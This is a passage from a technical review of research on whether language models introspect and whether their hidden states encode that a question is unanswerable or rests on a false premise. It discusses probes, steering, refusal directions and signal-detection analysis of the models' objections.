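The simplest way to find out whether a model considers a sentence sensible would seem to be to ask it. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared answers to such questions with the probabilities from which the models compute their text. For a minimal pair, the two methods compare different quantities:

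$$P(\text{The teacher bought the laptop}) \;\text{ against }\; P(\text{The laptop bought the teacher}),$$

$$P(\text{``1''} \mid \text{which sentence makes more sense, 1 or 2?}) \;\text{ against }\; P(\text{``2''} \mid \text{the same question}).$$

The two comparisons need not agree. Comparing probabilities depends on how well the model predicts ordinary text. Asking the model also requires it to understand the question, relate it to both sentences and produce the right symbol. Hu and Levy found that the models' answers were generally worse than judgments based on their probabilities, and that the two diverged more as the question moved further from predicting the next word. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The models they tested are several generations old, but Kauf, Lenci and colleagues found the same advantage for probabilities in 2024 with models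 trained to follow instructions.

When the answers are right, they may still have nothing to do with the model's own probabilities. A model could judge a sentence much as it would judge any other claim, from what it has learned about English. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested this on 21 open models in *Language models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language* (2025), using grammar and word prediction. They argued that if model A consults its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a model B that has learned almost the same things. In outline, they looked for a positive value of

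$$\text{agreement}(J_A, P_A) - \text{agreement}(J_A, P_B),$$

where $J_A$ stands for A's answers and $P_A$ and $P_B$ for the two models' probabilities. Suppose that A's answers agree with its own probabilities on 85 of 100 pairs, which looks like self-knowledge. If they also agree with B's probabilities on 85 pairs, the difference is zero, and the agreement shows only that both models know English.

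The models' answers and probabilities were both highly accurate, but Song, Hu and Mahowald found no evidence that the models had special access to their own probabilities. They did not test nonsense, though the same reasoning should apply to it. When a model replies that a question is incoherent, it may be making a new judgement of the text, with the words "is this incoherent?" in the prompt, rather than reporting something it had already registered.

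### Planting a concept inside the model

A faulty sentence is always visible in the prompt, so a model can comment on it without monitoring its own hidden states. To rule this out, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic put the anomaly inside the model in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025). He steered the model along a direction for a concept such as bread, found by comparing a prompt about the concept with neutral ones. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The text did not indicate whether a thought had been injected or which concept it concerned. The best Claude model both detected the injection and named the concept in roughly a fifth of trials at the best settings, with very few false alarms.

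Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two open models that are much larger than those in most studies of hidden states, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts and varied the layer and the strength of the injection. These are the rates for each model's worst and best layers:

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
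|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The rates exclude garbled and off-topic replies, which strong injections often caused. With no false alarms in thirty trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

An injection could make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Injected models did not start saying yes to plain questions whose answer is obviously no, but the results for stranger questions were less clear. At one layer and strength, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on layers where Qwen reported injections in itself clearly more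 often, and where it said yes to the absurd questions less often than to the real one. The evidence for detection holds up at those layers, but it depends on choosing the settings carefully.

### Detecting that something is wrong, but not what

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the planted concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "butter" for "bread". When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, but Llama shows no such preference.

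Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is largely independent of content, and three further experiments support them. In one, they replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the planted concept itself, such as "Bread." At the layers where this helped most, Qwen named the concept correctly 17.7 percentage points more often and detected the injection 11.4 points more often. In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. It detected the injection about as often, but at the later layers it mentioned the concept far less. The third measured when guesses appeared in a reply. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 15 words for one injection layer and 43 for another. A likely interpretation is that the model detects a disturbance early, and continued steering then pushes its text towards the right word, as it would in any reply.

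In some trials, the model denied an injection even though its middle layers showed signs of one. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials with Lindsey's original 50 concepts. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection. It dropped again in the late layers, and the model answered no. Injections lowered the ratio on ordinary questions with the answer no, so a general drift towards "yes" does not explain the result. Among these experiments, this is the closest parallel to a model registering that a question is nonsensical and answering it anyway, although here the prompt had asked about the anomaly.

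### Explaining the reports from the input

A model might be able to detect a disturbance without monitoring itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and it must come from a representation about those states. The paper gives the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state gets too large. The rule would be accurate but would involve no self-examination.

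Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences into two groups by the position of their hidden states along a direction. After seeing examples with the group labels, a model learned to label new sentences, apparently by consulting its own states. But the sentences described everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her, so the groups could also follow from the meaning. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the embeddings alone, and it matched or beat the model's performance. When they shuffled the training labels, so that the direction no longer corresponded to any meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common group.

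Results were no better in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who asked models to predict how strongly they held a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt claimed that the capital was Rome. They computed the strength from hidden states and sorted it into three groups. For the belief learned in training, Gemma 3 27B predicted the right group 48% of the time, while a probe that received only the embeddings of the country and the false capital reached 57%. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 46% and 50%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe picks up how common the names are.

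Planted concepts pass the first condition, because the prompt contains no trace of them. But in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my states" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they altered no hidden states but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but on these trials they frequently reported an injection when the only other option was nothing. With a third option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injection, while Qwen3 leaned towards reporting nothing. Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test and failed this one, and Qwen2.5 72B hardly ever reported anything.

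The models seem to respond to irregularity in general. This undercuts the claim that they inspect their own states, but it is mildly encouraging for detecting nonsense, because a faulty question ought to trigger the same kind of response. This has not been tested. Singh and colleagues' odd prompts were intelligible instructions, and the models answered only after being told that an anomaly was possible. A general signal would also be of limited use to someone who has asked a faulty question. Mariah's grandmother needs to be told that a quarter of 364 is not 182, and a signal that carries no content could at most prompt the model to go back and check.

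## What models encode about a faulty question before they answer

To find out whether a model registers a fault in a question that someone might really ask, researchers read the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model starts its reply. They usually look for answerability, which is whether the question has an answer that a model could properly give. A question may lack an answer because a passage leaves it out, because nobody knows it, because it is a matter of taste, or because the question has a false premise. Only the false premise is a fault in the question itself, and most of the early evidence concerns the other cases.

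### Questions that a passage does not answer

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three open models with 11 to 30 billion parameters passages paired with questions, some of which the passage did not answer. When the prompt did not mention that a question might be unanswerable, the models usually made up answers to the ones that were. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues scored how well the models identified unanswerable questions using F1, which combines the share of those questions that a method catches with the share of its catches that are right, up to a maximum of 100. On SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Google's Flan-UL2 scored 46.3. A hint in the prompt that some questions might be unanswerable raised its score to 92.3.

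A linear probe of the last layer, trained on 800 questions, scored 90.4 without the hint and 89.9 with it. The hint doubled the model's own score but barely changed the probe's, so the hidden states encoded whether a question was unanswerable even when the model's answers did not reflect it. A probe of the embeddings scored only 39.4, which suggests that single words were not enough to identify the unanswerable questions.

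Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether Flan-UL2 used this information by erasing it. They used a projection that changes the hidden states as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering answerability. The model's F1 score fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Its accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so general damage to the model may account for part of the drop in F1.

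Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, replaced the trained probe with difference-of-means directions. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and for several tokens after the question, then chose among them by steering. The prompt told the model to write "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer, so they added each candidate to the hidden states and measured

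$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\log p_i - \log(1-p_i)\right],$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the first token of "unanswerable" on question $i$. A candidate that raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the score from −2.2 to 0. The winning direction always came from around the middle of the network.

On the collection it came from, the direction averaged an F1 score of 83.7 in Llama 3 8B and 82.4 in Gemma 3 12B, slightly below a trained probe's 86.5 and 87.8. On other collections, the trained probe caught 30.2% fewer unanswerable questions, while the direction caught only 7.4% fewer. Choosing a new cut-off for each collection recovered most of the direction's loss. The direction therefore ranked questions similarly across collections, but its scores shifted between them, so no single cut-off worked for all.

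Steering along the direction changed how often the models declined to answer, but did not make them better at choosing when to decline. A strong push towards "unanswerable" made them decline 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones.

Transfer is less reliable than these averages suggest. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Google's Gemma 2 to detect unanswerable questions in SQuAD, then tested them on other kinds of unanswerable question. The probes reached about 90% accuracy on SQuAD. They also did well on equations with an undefined variable, but poorly on questions about the age of a person who might or might not be famous. Single features from a sparse autoencoder reached about 80% on SQuAD and also transferred unevenly. Some features did work well on the other kinds of question, but a search on SQuAD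 did not find them.

### How much the kinds of unanswerable question share

If models had one general signal for "this question has no proper answer", directions computed from different kinds of question would point the same way. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for missing evidence, unsolvable mathematical problems and false premises in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between pairs of directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles.

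They then extracted the single direction that best summarises all three, which accounted for 55–67% of their combined squared length. The share would be 33% if the three directions were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. If every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.4, it would be (1 + 2 × 0.4)/3, or 60%, so the result is consistent with moderate overlap.

Adding this shared direction made the models abstain on 78–100% of questions they had previously answered, compared with at most 13% for a random direction of the same length. It also made them report faults in valid questions. When steered and asked "Who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony?" (Cleopatra), Llama 3.1 8B replied that there was no record of any such person, and a Qwen model replied that the question rested on a false premise.

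A direction can also reflect accidental differences between two sets of questions. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, avoided this with minimal pairs. They paired "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", which asks about an invented book, with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. To make a question ambiguous, they removed the year from "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" In Qwen3 4B, directions from such pairs had a larger effect on how often the model abstained than directions from unmatched collections did. The comparison somewhat favours the matched pairs, because the test questions were built the same way. The directions for ambiguity and for invented names had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 at the layers where each worked best.

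Neither study supports the idea of a single detector for all faulty questions. A probe that works on one kind of question may partly work on another, but how well has to be tested in each case.

### Right answers, wrong answers and questions without answers

A model may be right to decline a question because the question has no proper answer or because the model would get the answer wrong. Wagner (2026) separated these cases in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* by sorting each model's replies into three groups: correct answers to answerable questions, wrong answers to answerable questions, and replies to unanswerable questions. The study used five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They were tested on the SelfAware question set and correctly answered only 28–42% of its answerable questions.

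For each question, Wagner recorded two measures of confidence (the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the uncertainty about its first token) and the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Wagner then trained the same type of classifier on the confidence measures and on the hidden state, so that a trained probe was not compared with an untrained score. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

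| Classifier trained on | Correct or wrong answer? | Answerable or unanswerable question? |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Output confidence gives some indication of whether an answer is right but almost none of whether the question has an answer. The averages for Gemma 2 2B show why. Each row has its own standardised scale, where 0 is the average over all the questions used to set that scale.

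| Score | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability, from the hidden state | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

The model was about as confident when it answered an unanswerable question as when it got an answerable one wrong. A confidence threshold strict enough to block answers to unanswerable questions would also block most wrong answers to answerable ones, along with many correct answers. The answerability score correctly grouped the wrong answers with the correct ones, because both were answers to answerable questions.

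When Wagner retrained the probe's direction without any of the wrongly answered questions, it still grouped those questions with the correctly answered ones and separated them from the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98. This is evidence against the objection that the probe learned the grouping from its original labels, which put all answerable questions in one class.

### What the words give away

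An AUROC of 0.99 on SelfAware is weaker evidence that models recognise unanswerable questions than it appears, because the dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, took the 1,032 unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and the 2,337 answerable ones from three existing quiz and reading collections. The unanswerable questions include "How come god was born from nothingness?" and a request to choose between a trip into space and one to the bottom of the sea. Yin and colleagues chose answerable questions that were similar to the unanswerable ones, but trivia questions and philosophical questions still use different words, which may account for part of the score.

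Wagner measured how much this matters with a classifier that only counts how often each word appears in a question. It uses no language model, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.87. Vocabulary alone could therefore account for most of the probe's performance, and a probe could score 0.97 by distinguishing the style of a discussion forum from that of a quiz. The test that Slobodkin and colleagues ran on the embeddings does not rule this out, because a hidden state deep in the network can summarise the vocabulary of a whole question.

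Without access to a model's internals, asking whether it can answer a question correctly can provide a signal beyond output confidence. When Wagner did this, the probability the models gave to "yes" separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.88 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.59–0.66 in the Qwen models.

To look for a signal beyond vocabulary, Wagner used identically worded factual questions about real and invented countries. A probe trained on SelfAware in Gemma 2 2B separated the two with an AUROC of 0.76, although SelfAware contains very different questions, such as ones about the origin of god. A probe trained on the countries reached 0.64 on SelfAware. Some of the signal therefore carries over between very different questions, but much less than 0.97–0.99 would suggest. As with towns like Staakess, the probe may also be responding to unfamiliar names. Output confidence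 alone separated real from invented countries with an AUROC of 0.90, because the model was less confident about names it had never seen.

A separate experiment on all of SelfAware compared what Llama 3.1 8B encoded about each question with whether it abstained. A linear probe at layer 15 of 32 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. The model abstained on 252 of the 1,032 unanswerable questions (24.4%) and 641 of the 2,337 answerable ones (27.4%), so whether it abstained was almost unrelated to whether the question was answerable. Some of the abstentions on answerable questions may have been sensible, since the model does not know every answer.

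The unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway lay further towards the unanswerable end of this direction than those it declined. They averaged −1.82, compared with −1.47 for the declined questions, on a scale where answerable questions averaged about +1.5. If the model's replies depended on this direction, the declined questions should have lain furthest towards that end. However, the two groups overlapped a great deal, and a small model labelled the replies. The experimenters checked only 15 of those labels by hand.

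One explanation is that the direction tracks something correlated with answerability, such as how plausible a question sounds. In that case, there would be no reason to expect the model to abstain on the questions at the far end. Wagner's word counts support this explanation, because two classes of questions that differ so much in vocabulary probably also differ in plausibility, topic and tone. The experiment did not include steering, which could show whether the direction affects the replies at all.

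### Real questions with false premises

A better test needs faulty and sound questions from the same people in the same setting. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them have a false premise. One user asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", though power plants do not store current. Another asked why people in saunas don't get badly burned if water has to be at 100 degrees to become steam.

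CREPE is the better test. The word-counting classifier scores 0.87 on SelfAware but 0.59 on CREPE, so a probe can rely much less on vocabulary. CREPE's faults are also the kind that matter in practice. Each question is fluent and sincere, and most of what it assumes is true, so it doesn't look odd. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are mostly sensible questions with no settled answer.

Wagner gave the same five models 500 sound questions from CREPE and 500 with false premises, with these results:

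| Signal | AUROC, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on output confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether its own answer is right | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether the question has a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Counting the question's words | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
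| Difference-of-means direction from CREPE | 0.74–0.78 |

The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. Asking them directly whether a question had a false premise helped only a little in telling the two apart. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, gave sound questions an average probability of 0.93 of being free of false premises, and gave questions with a false premise 0.84. In every model, the direction and the probe from CREPE detected false premises better than any measure based on the model's answers.

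This advantage is modest, since a score with an AUROC of 0.75 still ranks a sound question as more suspect than a faulty one in a quarter of such pairs. Lavi and colleagues had seen a similar drop. Their directions from reading passages reached F1 scores of 71–79 on SelfAware but only 59–62 on CREPE, even with a new cut-off for each.

Part of the shortfall may come from the labels. Yu and colleagues used the most popular reply to each question to decide whether the question contained a false premise, and their annotators still sometimes disagreed. People who could search the web but not see that reply reached an F1 score of 70.9, averaged over the two classes, against 85.1 for people who could see it. Of 44 errors the first group made, about a third came from real ambiguity, such as whether the person asking had assumed the disputed point. A model may also not know that a premise is false,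 in which case its hidden states would not encode the fault.

The word-counting baseline might also be too easy to beat. Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model, on the text of the questions alone, and it reached an averaged F1 score of 66.9. F1 is not directly comparable to AUROC, but the result shows that a classifier with no access to the larger models' hidden states can learn a good deal about which questions tend to be mistaken. A probe on CREPE could similarly learn how confused people phrase their questions, even if the model never compared the premise with what it learned in training about power plants. Testing on minimal pairs would control for this.

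Wagner also calculated what would happen if the probe were used to choose which questions a model answers. The aim was a statistical guarantee that the model would answer at most 15% of the questions with false premises. Four of the five models met this target, but they could then answer only 9–25% of the sound questions. A signal of this strength would be more useful for flagging questions for further checking than for refusing them.

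The models' confidence on these questions is also a problem for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the models had answered wrongly with uncertainty, but by only 2 to 5 points on those they had answered wrongly with confidence. The experiment tested gaps in knowledge, not false premises, but if the pattern carries over, fluent answers to mistaken questions would be among the hardest to change by steering.

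### Telling a model to check for false premises

Li and colleagues' test of contradictory mathematics problems did not show whether a model told to look for errors would also object to sound problems. Wagner next tested this with questions from CREPE. Llama 3.1 8B answered 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, none of which had been used to train the probe. With an ordinary prompt, the model did not explicitly contest any of the false premises. When also instructed to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it contested 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. For instance, it wrongly claimed that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic".

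Wagner then gave the extra instruction only to the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspect, and the rest got the ordinary prompt. The model now contested 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. Both figures are lower than before, the second much lower, so the percentages alone don't clearly show whether the model became better at telling the two apart or only objected less often.

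Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements of this kind, separates the two. It assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence of a fault, and that the model objects when the evidence passes a cut-off. The evidence varies from question to question along a bell curve, and the curve for faulty questions lies further along than the curve for sound ones. Moving the cut-off changes both rates of objection together. The distance between the curves, measured in standard deviations, stays the same and is called d′ ("d-prime"):

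$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the share of faulty questions that the model contests, $F$ is the share of sound questions that it contests, and $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. A $d'$ of 0 means that the model objects to both kinds equally often. For the instruction alone, $z(0.74)$ is 0.64 and $z(0.57)$ is 0.18, so

$$d' = 0.64 - 0.18 \approx 0.47,$$

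where the last digit reflects unrounded values. With the probe, $z(0.42)$ is −0.20 and $z(0.14)$ is −1.08, which gives

$$d' = -0.20 - (-1.08) = 0.88.$$

The model with the probe therefore discriminates better and also objects less often. If Llama had kept its original $d'$ of 0.47 and only become more cautious, contesting 14% of sound questions, it would have contested about 27% of the false premises rather than 42%.

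Wagner repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and added a control that gave the instruction to a random 35% of questions. The values of $d'$ follow from the reported rates.

| Model | Which questions get the instruction | False premises contested | Sound questions contested | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | all | 74% | 57% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 0.88 |
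| Qwen2.5 7B | all | 76% | 78% | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | a random 35% | 27% | 27% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% chosen by the probe | 41% | 16% | 0.77 |

Qwen2.5 7B did not distinguish the two kinds of question at all when it checked every question, so nearly all of its later success came from the probe. With 120 questions of each kind, each $d'$ has a standard error of about 0.17 to 0.18, so Qwen's improvement is too large to be due to chance. Llama's improvement of 0.41 is less certain, though both conditions used the same questions, which should make the comparison more precise than the separate standard errors suggest.

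These values also agree with the AUROCs from the larger experiment. Under the same assumptions about bell curves,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns a point on the standard bell curve back into the share of the area to its left. A $d'$ of 0.47 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.63, and 0.88 corresponds to 0.73. When Wagner asked Llama directly about false premises its AUROC was 0.65, and the probe's was 0.73. The instruction seems to have given the model a reason to object without giving it any better idea of where, and the probe supplied about as much discrimination as its own score would predict.

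### False alarms at realistic rates

In an equal mix of faulty and sound questions, the probe raises the share of Llama's objections that respond to a false premise from 56% to 75%. Wagner overstates this gain in writing that the probe roughly triples precision.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions from a collection of real conversations with chatbots and found that about 13% had a false premise. The sample is small, so this is a rough estimate, but at that rate 1,000 questions would include 130 faulty and 870 sound ones. Llama with the instruction on every question would contest 96 of the faulty questions and 496 of the sound ones. With the probe, it would contest 55 faulty and 122 sound ones, which is still more than two unjustified objections for every justified one.

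Methods that do not read hidden states have the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues compared ways of making models catch false premises, from a simple instruction to systems that list a question's assumptions and check each one. Across open models with about 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the methods that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones. When they weighted the results for a 13% share of faulty questions, simply asking the model to answer performed best.

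They traced the problem to the checking step. Given true and false assumptions from questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Its $d'$ was about 1.0, better than Llama's, but it had a strong tendency to object. On simple facts about people, places and works, with access to web search, it rejected 94% of false assumptions and accepted 76% of true ones, a $d'$ of about 2.2. A more capable model with good evidence can therefore tell true assumptions from false ones much better than the small models in Wagner's experiment. However, these tests presented each assumption as a separate statement, so the model did not have to find it in the question.

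An objection also has to be correct to help the person who asked. Wagner compared the objections with the corrections recorded in CREPE, using a model that judges whether one text implies another. Only 53% of Llama's explicit objections to false premises passed this check. Some of the rest contained new errors, and some were probably correct but worded differently. If the same proportion held when the probe chose the questions, about 22% of the false premises would receive an explicit and correct objection.

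## Why the signal often fails to change the answer

Wagner's probe improved Llama's replies because a program outside the model read the hidden state and changed the prompt. With an ordinary prompt, Llama computed the same hidden state but contested none of the false premises. Researchers have offered several explanations for such gaps. The signal may not feed the mechanism that makes a model decline requests. It may reach the output but be outweighed by a fixed bias. The model may start answering before it has checked whether the question makes sense. Or the model may be behaving as it learned to, since people also go along with odd questions. Several of these could be true at once. In long texts, the signal may also fade before the reply begins, as it seemed to in the story about Tim's jeans.

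### Recognising the impossible and refusing the harmful

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the hidden states governs whether chat models refuse harmful requests. If models used the same mechanism to decline impossible questions, a direction that marks impossibility should point the same way as the refusal direction. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested this on 11 open chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

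Researchers wrote 800 pairs of mathematics questions and 800 pairs of questions about Python code. In each pair, one question has an answer and the other breaks a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model gave it as 0. A line of code that applies a text operation to the number 1 raises an error, but a model gave its output as "True".

Du and Hu first removed from each hidden state the 100 directions along which answerable prompts vary most, which they take to reflect mainly topic and format. They then computed a difference-of-means direction, which separated possible from impossible prompts with an average AUROC of 0.939 and a minimum of 0.841 across models and subjects. Prompt length did not distinguish the two groups. Difficulty explained little of the separation, since a comparison of hard with easy answerable questions reached an AUROC of only 0.61.

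The direction for refusing harmful requests came from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Its cosine similarity with the impossibility direction averaged 0.087, so the two are almost at right angles. Du and Hu conclude that models recognise impossibility but do not connect it to refusal.

The low similarity between the impossibility and refusal directions depends partly on the removal step. For example, if the impossibility direction is (3, 1, 0) and the refusal direction is (3, 0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0.9. Removing the first coordinate leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. In the real models, the average similarity without any removal was 0.240, and it reached 0.781 in one case. Du and Hu attribute about four fifths of this overlap to topic and format. But a model's later layers receive the whole hidden state, including the parts that the analysis removed. The refusal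 direction also separated possible from impossible mathematics questions with an average AUROC of 0.834, so it carries some information about the difference.

Refusal may also be the wrong comparison. A model can correctly answer that the cotangent of −540° is undefined without refusing anything. Du and Hu found no outright refusals among the responses to the 50 impossible prompts they checked for each model and subject. They therefore computed another direction by comparing impossible prompts whose fault the model pointed out with those it answered anyway. This direction had an average similarity of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and only 0.08 with the refusal direction. Objecting to an impossible prompt is thus partly connected to recognising impossibility, but only weakly connected to refusing harmful requests.

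Models can also decline without relying on the direction for harmful requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, although nearly all of them used the same harmless prompts for comparison, which tends to make them more alike. Removing the safety direction nearly ended refusals of harmful requests, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were people. So a right angle between the directions for impossibility and safety refusal doesn't show that the impossibility signal can't lead to a refusal.

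Steering gives better evidence about whether the impossibility signal can affect replies. Du and Hu added the signal's direction while models answered sound questions, and subtracted it on impossible questions whose fault the models had pointed out. In Mistral 7B, this switched replies between answering and objecting 33 to 44 percentage points more often than a random direction did, in both subjects, whether the direction was added or subtracted. For sound questions about code, the share of replies that switched to an objection rose from 2.1% to 35.4% as the steering became eight times as strong.

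The other three models were less consistent. Steering changed their replies about code by 22 to 52 points more than steering along a random direction did. In mathematics, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B stopped objecting when Du and Hu subtracted the direction, but produced garbled text when Du and Hu added enough of it on questions that made sense. Qwen3 14B responded poorly to both subtracting and adding. A language model assigned most of the labels, with only partial checking by a person, so the figures are approximate.

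These results show that amplifying the signal can make a model object, but not why the signal is usually too weak to do so on its own. Refusal training is not the main cause, since models trained only to predict text already encoded impossibility, with an average AUROC of about 0.98, and the angle to the refusal direction was already wide. The results apply best to formal impossibility. When Du and Hu added the direction on questions that a passage did answer, it changed the replies by only 4 to 24 points more than a random direction did. They couldn't measure the effect of subtracting it on questions that the passage didn't answer, because the models declined too few of them.

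### A correct ranking behind a fixed bias

A signal can reach the output and still have no effect on the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small open model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a negation. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

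A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, on types of argument that were not in its training data. By this measure alone, the model would seem to hold a verdict that its answers conceal. But Villuri and colleagues also looked at the logits from which the model chose its answer. They computed the margin

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no}),$$

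which makes the model answer "yes" whenever $m$ is above zero. The margin needs no probe and no training, and it already separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The probe therefore added 0.076.

An invented example with six conclusions shows how this is possible.

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with a cut-off of 0 | Answer with a cut-off of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
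| A | yes | 7 | yes | yes |
| B | yes | 6 | yes | yes |
| C | yes | 5 | yes | yes |
| D | no | 5.5 | yes | yes |
| E | no | 4 | yes | no |
| F | no | 3 | yes | no |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 0.89. But every margin is above zero, so the model answers "yes" all six times and gets three right. Even for F, "yes" is about $e^3$, or 20, times as likely as "no". Raising the cut-off from zero to 4.5 makes five of the six answers right without changing anything inside the model.

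In Qwen3 0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single cut-off on 29 types of argument, tested it on the thirtieth and repeated this for each type. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. This is about the most that the ranking allows. Under the same bell-curve assumptions that link $d'$ to the AUROC, the best accuracy on an even mix is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right).$$

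An AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.71 and a best accuracy of about 80%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as the cut-off. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 82%, but mostly preserved the model's ranking of the conclusions.

The bias varied with the prompt. Across five models and 90 combinations of wording and answer labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). A version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model without assistant training had a strong bias towards "yes", so the bias does not come only from learned agreeableness.

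Questions in ordinary chat usually have no yes-or-no answer, but a similar competition occurs over the first words of the reply. To object, the model must give the start of an objection a higher probability than the start of an answer. After Cammarata's preamble, GPT-3 ranked "yo" above "A" for the question about bonks. An instruction to check for errors can likewise make an objection more probable, which would also explain why it makes models object to sound questions.

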